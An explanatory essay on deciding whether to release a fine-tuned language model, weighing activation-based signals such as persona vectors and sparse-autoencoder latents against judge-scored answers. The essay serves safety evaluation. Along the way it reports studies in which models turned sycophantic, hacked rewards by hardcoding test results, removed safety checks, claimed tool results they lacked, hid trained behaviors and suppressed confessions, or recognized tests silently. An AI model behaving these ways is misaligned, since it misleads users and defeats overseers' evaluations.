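# Activation-Based and Behavioral Evidence in Deciding Whether to Release a Fine-Tuned Model

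## Two ways to test whether fine-tuning changed a model's character

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Businesses use it to fit a general model to one job. Kaplan (2026) gives customer service, legal research and medical triage as typical cases in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The training examples cover only that job, but training on them changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine every answer it gives, so its behavior can also shift on subjects outside the dataset.

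Before releasing a fine-tuned model, developers can test for such a shift by asking the model questions and having another language model rate the answers. They can also measure the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes inside its layers as it processes text. Rating answers works on any model a tester can query, but measuring activations requires access to the model's internals, which, as Kaplan points out, API users do not have.

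Suppose a retailer fine-tunes an openly available model on 20,000 old chats from its support desk, whose agents earned good customer ratings partly by giving way in arguments. The new assistant has the company's tone and knows the returns procedure, but the team that built it worries that it may have become sycophantic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. If a customer wrote that the label on a wool coat allows a hot wash, when the label forbids it, the original model would correct the customer, but the new one might agree and apologize.

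Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause broad harmful behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious replies to prompts unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in several other fields. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

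Support chats are seldom that bad, but training data can cause misalignment without looking harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The worst of those datasets were too absurd for any retailer to train on, but the retailer still has reason to test for more than sycophancy.

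### Scoring the answers

A behavioral test starts with prompts. For the support assistant, these would include messages in which a customer says something false and ordinary messages that the assistant might answer with unprompted flattery. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits and put every question in six wordings. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar, so the statistics treat the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent units.

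The team then samples several answers to each message, because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed. The same message can therefore get a firm correction on one run and a meek apology on the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, drew 50 or 100 answers to every question to capture the full range of responses.

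A judge model receives each answer with the question and a rubric, which describes the trait and what low and high ratings mean. It returns a judge score from 0 (no trace of the trait) to 100 (strong expression). Hunter and colleagues first have their judge rate whether an answer offers any evidence about the trait, and they discard answers rated below 50. In the retailer's test, this would remove replies that only ask for an order number.

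Many researchers use a finer version of the score. A judge is itself a language model, so before it writes a rating it assigns a probability to every rating it could write. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, take the average of the possible ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the judge gives 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, while the remaining 0.1 falls on words that are not ratings. The score is then

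(75 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.3 + 70 × 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 68 / 0.9 ≈ 75.6

Su and colleagues drop the answer if less than 0.25 of the probability falls on numbers. Weighting helps detect small changes. A judge may output "75" for both the old and the new model but shift some probability from 70 to 80 for the new one, which raises the weighted score.

Finally, the team averages the scores over all answers and does the same for the original model, which may already have been somewhat sycophantic. Suppose the original averages 22 and the support assistant 41. Whether that 19-point difference is large depends on how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan measures this variation by comparing two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tracked seven traits, including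 sycophancy, through repeated rounds of fine-tuning. They counted only increases of at least 15 points, to exclude run-to-run noise in their judge's scores. The retailer's 19-point increase exceeds that threshold, though a judge can also make errors that averaging repeated scores doesn't remove.

An average score can hide a few extreme answers. If 95 answers in 100 score 10 and the other five score 90, the mean is 14, the same as for a model that scores 14 every time. The share of answers beyond a set threshold can distinguish the two models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate how well aligned each answer was and reported the share that scored below 30.

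### Measuring the activations

A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Nghiem and colleagues studied, each vector holds 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that certain directions in the space of these vectors correspond to features, and that projecting a vector onto one of these directions shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in the processing.

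A trait direction is a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as sycophancy. It is often called a persona vector, a name introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025. Building on that work, Moskvoretskii and colleagues use two opposed prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. Twenty questions in five phrasings of the instruction yield 100 answers per trait. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that pass on both. They average the activations over each remaining answer's tokens at one layer, then subtract the mean for the trait-suppressing prompts from the mean for the trait-eliciting prompts. If both sets of answers address the same questions, the subtraction largely removes the subject matter and leaves the difference in manner. The internal measurement therefore also depends on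 a judge model, which selects the answers used to compute the direction.

Nghiem and colleagues record activations at the last token of the input, just before the model would begin to reply, so they don't use written answers. They combine each of 30 questions with five system prompts that embody a trait and five that contradict it, which gives 150 activations for each set of prompts. They then subtract one set's mean activation from the other's and divide the result by its length to get a unit direction, a vector of length one.

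The projection shift is the distance that a model's average activation has moved along the trait direction after fine-tuning. It is a dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results:

projection shift = (mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before) · unit trait direction

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (5, 6) on trait-eliciting prompts and (2, 2) on trait-suppressing ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that, on neutral prompts, the retailer's original model averages (1, 2) and the support assistant averages (3, 3). The change is (2, 1), and the projection shift is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A larger change in activations can produce no projection shift if it is perpendicular to the trait direction. For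 example, a change of (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but its projection shift is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

The figure of 2.0 also needs a scale. The typical size of activations differed about eighty-fold across the models Nghiem and colleagues studied, so they divide the shift by the length of the original model's mean activation when they compare models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues express the shift in standard deviations.

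Researchers must name a trait before they can build a direction for it, but sparse autoencoders allow a wider search. These are separately trained networks that decompose activations into a very large number of features, called SAE latents, only a few of which are active at once. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, recorded each latent's average activation on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much that average rose. One latent near the top, which they labeled "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to recognize a property, such as whether a statement is true. Projection shifts, SAE latents and probes are all internal signals, meaning any measurement taken from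 activations.

### Choices that alter the projection shift

Two teams can measure the same pair of models and get different projection shifts, partly because they may choose different layers. To choose a layer, Nghiem and colleagues add the trait direction to the activations at several layers, a technique called steering, and look for one where this changes the model's answers strongly while the text stays coherent. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in short-answer writing and grading, uses a single layer about halfway up each model for all traits.

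The choice of token positions also matters. *Persona Matters* computes its directions in three ways, from the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain that an average over the prompt can pick up information scattered through it but may dilute the signal, whereas the last token often holds what bears most directly on the next word. For the support assistant, the last token of the input shows the model's state just before it answers the customer, and an average over the response shows its state while it answers.

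The choice of text also affects the measurement, though this is easier to overlook. Nghiem and colleagues run the same 115 neutral prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and measure activations before either generates any text, so any difference comes from the models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have each fine-tuned model answer 50 neutral questions and project the activations from those answers onto a trait direction. A fawning answer can push activations along the sycophancy direction in any model that processes it, so their result can reflect a change in the text as well as a change in the model.

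Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, show how to separate the parts. They split the total change in mean activation into two terms:

- change from the text = original model on the new answers − original model on its own old answers
- change from the model = fine-tuned model on the new answers − original model on the same new answers

The text and model terms can differ widely. In one model fine-tuned to give personal advice, the text contributed about −0.06 standard deviations to the shift along a direction for the default assistant character, and the model contributed about −0.63. A team that looked only at the text term would have concluded that fine-tuning had changed almost nothing. Even a carefully specified shift may come partly from fine-tuning itself, since Hunter and colleagues found that models change in characteristic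 ways whichever trait the training targets.

### Four outcomes and the decisions they raise

Once the retailer's team has set a threshold for each signal, the support assistant must land in one of four places.

| Outcome | Projection shift | Judge score | Possible explanations | Decision it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Below threshold | Below threshold | The chats did no harm, or both tests missed it | Release now or test further |
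| Both flagged | Above threshold | Above threshold | The assistant gives way to customers, and its activations have moved to match | Hold, then retrain on amended chats |
| Internal only | Above threshold | Below threshold | The prompts failed to bring the tendency out, or the shift has no effect on answers | Release or hold |
| Behavior only | Below threshold | Above threshold | The trait direction does not capture this kind of sycophancy, or the judge is wrong | Hold, or recheck the ratings first |

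Published experiments include examples of the first three. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on number sequences with sinister associations, a dataset its makers had designed to cause emergent misalignment. The dataset did not cause it in these models, and their activations changed little.

Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, gradually raising the share of harmful advice, and took internal readings with code from Nghiem and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings and the answers changed together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, the readings changed just as steadily, but the answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of the training data was harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the model's answers changed too.

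The behavior-only outcome can arise when a detector measures only the traits that somebody chose in advance, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say theirs does. For example, the retailer might have built its sycophancy direction from flattering answers, while the chats taught the assistant to grant refunds that the rules forbid. A judge with a well-written rubric would flag those refunds, but the projection shift might stay close to zero.

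Holding the assistant back gives the team time for more tests but delays the launch. Retraining takes more work, and the team has to know what to change. It therefore has to decide which of the 20,000 chats to flag for review or removal, which it can also do before any training. Either kind of evidence can help. A judge model can rate the agents' replies against the sycophancy rubric, or the team can run the chats through the original model and project the activations onto the trait direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses activations. It extracts a sycophancy direction from each model, confirms that steering along it makes answers more or less sycophantic, and then projects the datasets from every stage of training onto it to find which ones activate it most. If the team flags a chat by mistake, the retailer usually loses one usable chat out of 20,000, whereas mistakenly flagging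 the finished assistant can stop the launch.

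## The case for letting judged behavior decide

When the two signals disagree about the support assistant, the retailer could decide by the judge scores. The team would release a model that answers well on a good set of tests, whatever its projection shift, and hold one that answers badly. The team might use activations to understand a failure, but it could not block a release based on them alone.

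The main argument for this policy is that only the assistant's answers affect customers. A shift along the sycophancy direction harms nobody unless it leads to a bad answer, such as agreeing to a hot wash that ruins a customer's wool coat. If the assistant corrects mistaken customers in thousands of realistic tests, holding it back because of a projection shift of 2.0 delays the launch and may not protect anyone.

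Internal signals also get their meaning from behavior. Researchers label a list of 4,096 numbers as the sycophancy direction because prompts for sycophantic answers move activations along it and steering along it makes answers more sycophantic. On this argument, a projection shift is a prediction about answers, and the team should rely on the answers themselves when they are available. The argument is weaker if the tests leave out some situations, since the shift may predict answers that nobody has sampled.

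Third, a judged conversation gives the owner of a blocked model much more to check than a projection shift does. Many businesses upload their data to a provider and expect a working model back. If the provider refuses to deploy the model, it can show the customer a conversation in which the assistant approves the hot wash. The customer can then check the answer against the label, dispute the judge's rating or look for the training chats that caused the mistake.

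### How trait directions depend on judges

A trait direction built from judge-filtered answers depends on the judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the same judge to filter the answers and to confirm that steering along the direction works. If that judge scored ordinary politeness as sycophancy, polite answers would pass the filter and the direction would partly measure politeness. The projection shift and the judge score could then agree because they share an error.

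However, the choice of judge seems to matter little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their extraction with a judge from another company and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.93 or higher for all four traits, including sycophancy. Changing the prompts mattered far more. Directions for "evil" built from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories had pairwise similarities below 0.5, although each could steer the model toward evil answers. These results make it unlikely that a direction is determined by one judge's quirks, but they can't rule out a mistake that both judges make.

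Nghiem and colleagues also use behavior in their method. They need no written answers to build a direction, but they still choose its layer by how steering affects answers.

### Finding hidden behavior with and without activations

If behavior is the better evidence, an investigator who works only with text should find hidden problems at least as well as one who can also read activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. One kind, deferring to users even when they are wrong, is close to the retailer's worry. Others include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and false citations on AI safety.

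The researchers started from the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B and taught it each behavior either through chats that demonstrated the behavior or through 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to stop. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalized the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two teaching methods and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

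An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model without knowing its behavior. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behavior, and another language model checked whether any of them matched. The agent repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

Black-box tools work only with text. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text with no chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once. White-box tools read or change activations. They include sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

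| Tool added to ordinary chat | Agent's success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Scaffolding helped because the agent used the plain tools badly, and the scaffold gave that work to a helper model. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called the tool. When it had prefilling, it often prefilled words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on chats and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

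White-box tools helped the agent on some targets. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because latents related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. On the KTO-trained models, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

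No white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, exposed the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

Some of the white-box failures came from the agent's reasoning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool surfaces relevant evidence but the agent fails to use it. A better investigator might get more from the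 same activations.

AuditBench is good evidence that text alone can reveal a lot, but weaker evidence about how to decide whether to release a model. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often each tool would flag a sound model. The white-box tools also examined only the finished model, whereas a projection shift compares it with the original. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did.

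The most successful black-box tools also produce text that no customer would see. Ordinary chat, which is closest to what customers do, revealed the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64 runs. The figure rose to 41 when the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that holds longer conversations with a model. The retailer has an easier task because it already suspects sycophancy, but it should test both single messages and conversations in which a customer keeps pushing.

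### Whether a judge score is "ground truth"

In AuditBench, the researchers know what is wrong with each model because they put it there. A retailer has no such ground truth, so its judge score is only an estimate of what customers will experience, and the quality of the prompts and the judge limits how accurate that estimate can be.

If 4% of customers' messages contain a false claim and the support assistant gives in to half of them, 2% of all messages get a sycophantic answer. That is 200 a day if the retailer receives 10,000 messages. A test set in which half the prompts contain false claims would give a rate of 25%, and one made up of routine questions would give zero. Both rates would be wrong for the retailer's customers even if the judge rated every answer correctly. The team can correct for this by measuring the rate for each type of message and weighting it by that type's share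 of real traffic. This estimate will still be wrong if the test prompts lack the cues that trigger the behavior, as happens in conditional misalignment, where a model gives harmful answers only to prompts that resemble its training data.

Researchers usually check the judge's validity against human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of answers and compared their choices with those of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. For "evil", one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs (93%) and the other on 29 of 30 (97%). For sycophancy, the figures were 90% and 93%.

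Those figures measure how often people agreed with the judge on easy pairs, in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. The support assistant's average differs from the original model's by 19 points, and many of the answers behind such averages could be borderline. Agreement on easy pairs is weak evidence of how well the judge rates borderline answers. The samples are also small. For 28 agreements in 30, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 98%.

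In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to rate 200 answers for ten personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores, and a judge model from a different company did equally well. This is a better test because the experts rated single answers and the set included intermediate ones.

However, the researchers had produced the answers by steering the model at four strengths, from suppressing a trait to strongly amplifying it. In their main experiment, this moved the average score for "outgoing" from 23 to 98 out of 100. A wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the experts' ratings vary with standard deviation s, and the judge adds independent errors with standard deviation e, the correlation is

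r = s / √(s² + e²)

A correlation of 0.91 implies that the size of the judge's errors, e, is about 0.46 times the variation among the answers, s. If the same judge made errors of the same size on answers that varied only a third as much, the correlation would fall to about 0.59. A retailer comparing two fairly similar assistants is closer to the second case. The ten traits also did not include sycophancy.

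Before relying on a judge, the retailer's team should have a few people rate answers from its own tests, including plenty that the judge scored between 20 and 70. The raters need to apply the rubric and ignore how pleasant an answer is, since a customer may enjoy being told that a hot wash is fine even when it isn't.

### Behavioral gates in commercial fine-tuning services

Providers that fine-tune models for customers already use the models' behavior to decide which to deploy. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If more examples in a category fail than its fixed threshold allows, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible.

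Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a two-stage check. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of harm. The customer can't change the thresholds, and the service keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. In its more general safety evaluations, Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to generate adversarial tests and another to label the results, so these measurements also depend on a model's judgment.

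Neither company's description of its gate mentions activations, and neither list of categories includes sycophancy or any other character trait. The support assistant could therefore approve every hot wash and still pass both gates. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, which leaves the retailer responsible for testing character. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) propose a broader check, in which an auditing agent examines the training data and the original and fine-tuned models before deployment.

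A developer can show a customer the bad answer, but the gates also make limited use of this advantage. The two companies describe messages that list the categories of harm, and neither mentions giving the customer the offending answers. Behavioral gates can also be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the checks after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same settings and random seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, but the thread doesn't establish the cause.

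OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI also relied on behavioral evidence for its own models, and in April 2025 that evidence conflicted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

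Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behavior was slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment tests measured it.

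OpenAI had to choose between the favorable numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched the model because users had responded well. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching the model was the wrong decision.

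OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. If that explanation is right, the A/B test was a poor safeguard, because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. The retailer could make the same mistake if its trial relied on customer ratings. Its agents earned good ratings partly by giving in to customers, so those ratings might favor the most sycophantic assistant.

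A defender of judged behavior can reply that OpenAI lacked the right behavioral test, and that a judge with a sycophancy rubric would probably have caught the problem. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports no such test of the update. It also reports no activation measurements, so we can't tell from this episode whether an internal signal would have done better. The episode does show that a policy of trusting behavior is incomplete until the developer decides which behavior to measure and whose judgment prevails when the results conflict.

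OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treating problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. A projection shift could be one of those proxies, though OpenAI doesn't mention using one.

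## The case for letting internal signals block a release

Under a stricter policy, the retailer would hold back the support assistant if its activations had moved far enough toward sycophancy, even if it had corrected every mistaken customer in the tests. One reason for this policy is that the team can sample only a few thousand answers before launch, while customers will send 10,000 messages a day, some unlike anything the team thought to try. If fine-tuning has given the assistant a bad tendency, its activations on ordinary prompts may show the change before any sampled answer does.

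### What a finite test can miss

Suppose the assistant gives way only when a customer threatens to post a bad review, which happens in one message out of 2,000. The team tests it on 500 messages drawn at random from real traffic. The probability that none of them contains such a threat is

(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.78

The assistant would probably get a perfect score and then give in to about five customers a day.

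Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of this result for models whose behavior depends on a hidden trigger. When the number of test prompts multiplied by the trigger's frequency is small (here 500 × 1/2,000 = 0.25), no tester who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment. A team that suspects that review threats are a trigger can include some in the test, so the danger is greatest with triggers that nobody has thought of.

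Internal access is only as useful as the tools for reading activations. Srivastava also calculates that the number of samples sufficient for a tester with a probe grows with the inverse square of the probe's quality, so halving the quality quadruples the number. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a tester can distinguish two models that behave identically in a test if their activations differ systematically, but it doesn't claim that current tools can guarantee this. Activations do sometimes hold information that answers omit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into text and found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized some conversations as tests without mentioning it.

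### OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent

The main support for this policy comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues, which OpenAI published in June 2025. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure or insecure code. Every copy answered 44 prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers used a judge model to count the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and they read a sample of the worst answers from each model they called misaligned.

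The researchers then took the 1,000 SAE latents whose activation on these prompts had risen most. A latent's activation can rise without affecting the answers, so they steered the original GPT-4o along each latent's direction and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They also steered misaligned models in the opposite direction and checked whether the answers improved. Strong steering can turn any model's output into nonsense, so they limited its strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

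Of the ten latents with the strongest effects, several concerned sarcasm, but the most powerful was the "toxic persona" latent, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The change in this one latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and Wang and colleagues could do the same with activations from a single prompt. The result is not fully independent, because they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. However, any one of those nine would have been enough to identify the most relevant latents, which makes a lucky fit less likely.

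### Activation rises before the score does

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong for health advice, and when 75% were incorrect for code. The toxic persona latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the answers, or 300 examples, were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0.

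If the same held for sycophancy, 1,000 bad chats among the retailer's 20,000 could change the assistant's activations before they changed any test answer. But the misalignment that the latent predicted appeared in other models, which had trained on more bad data. The 5% result therefore shows that the latent can detect small amounts of bad data, not that the models trained on those amounts would have harmed anyone.

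The experiment on reward hacking comes closer to showing that. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on automated checks, for example by skipping them or hardcoding the expected results. This model and a comparison model trained on honest answers both scored 0 on the 44 prompts, but the toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating model. The researchers then ran other tests, in which the cheating model more often claimed results from tools it couldn't use, removed safety checks in simulated tasks and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

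In this case a model with a clean score still misbehaved, and an internal signal differed between the two models. The latent served as a warning but did not fully explain the misbehavior. Steering the original GPT-4o along it increased invented facts and sabotage of safety checks, but not false claims about tools. A separate latent for deception had a stronger effect on those claims.

The toxic persona latent's activation also stayed fairly low in models fine-tuned on human-written data, including flawed code and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, mostly when their output was also becoming incoherent. A version of GPT-4o trained without refusals already suggested suicide to some users with ordinary problems, and fine-tuning it on harmless human data made such behavior more common. The retailer's chats are human-written too, so low activation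 of this latent would be weak evidence that the assistant is sound.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, they had prompts that brought it out, and a judge could recognize it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to stand out among the changes in activations. A longer and more varied training run could alter many features at once, and analyzing it might require different tools.

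The researchers also searched without the test prompts, ranking latents by how much their activation changed on the training data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still reached the top 100. A developer could find these four by reading what each of the top 100 responds to, but would still have to establish which ones affect behavior.

### Which changes matter

Later work has reproduced the central finding and made it harder to turn into a simple threshold. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful advice, latents related to manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) became more active, while latents related to refusal and safety became less active.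 One jailbreak latent in Gemma 3 27B could make 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The size of a latent's shift did not correlate with how strongly steering along that latent changed behavior. Most of the 200 latents that rose or fell most had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Vetter and colleagues had to read the latents' descriptions to choose about 30 candidates per model, and only a fifth of those induced misalignment. A rule that blocked any model with large shifts could therefore stop a release over a change in formatting, yet allow one with a small but harmful shift.

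Vetter and colleagues also compared each misaligned model with an otherwise identical model trained on good advice in the same field, which cancels out changes due to the subject matter. The retailer has only the original model for comparison, unless it pays someone to rewrite thousands of chats without the capitulations and trains a second assistant on them.

OpenAI researchers have tried to find the relevant latents more directly. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) note that the latents that change most do not necessarily cause the behavior. They instead use attribution, which estimates how much less likely an answer would become if a latent returned to its average level. They compute this for good and bad answers to the same prompt and look for the latents where the two estimates differ most.

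One of their two test cases, a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, is close to the retailer's worry. Attribution found more latents that could steer this behavior than ranking by change did. But attribution needs examples of the bad answers, 148 pairs here, so it can be used to explain a failure that a test has already found but not to warn of one before the first bad answer.

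A release gate should also check for latents whose activation falls after fine-tuning, which a search limited to rising latents would miss. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent that is most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Its activation fell more than any other latent's after training on bad advice, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model.

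*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the most skeptical of the later papers, reports that emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. It also reports that changes in the weights, and in the gradients that training uses to adjust them, did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Neither measurement uses activations, so the result is weak evidence against trait directions or SAE latents, but it is a reason to test each internal signal separately.

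### Bias that ordinary tests understated

In January 2026, Cyberey, Ji and Evans of the University of Virginia examined whether language models treat people differently by gender or race in simulated decisions. One task in their paper, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, was to classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.

The usual behavioral test varies the applicant's stated gender and compares the predictions. Cyberey and colleagues left the gender unstated and changed the model's activations. They built a gender direction from sentences containing gender stereotypes, removed the activations' existing component along it, and added the direction back at 11 strengths from masculine to feminine. They then fitted a line to the predicted probability of bad credit against these strengths. The slope measures how much the prediction depends on gender and should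 be close to zero for a fair model.

A third test checked the results against behavior by leaving the activations alone and adding first names to the profiles. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each test. A negative number means the model rated men as worse risks than women.

| Model | Gender stated | Steering along the gender direction | Names given almost only to one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
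| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

For Llama, the ordinary test suggested almost no bias, while the steering and name tests both showed a clear gap. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the ordinary test gave the opposite sign from the other two. Qwen's results were similar in all three tests, so it had little hidden bias.

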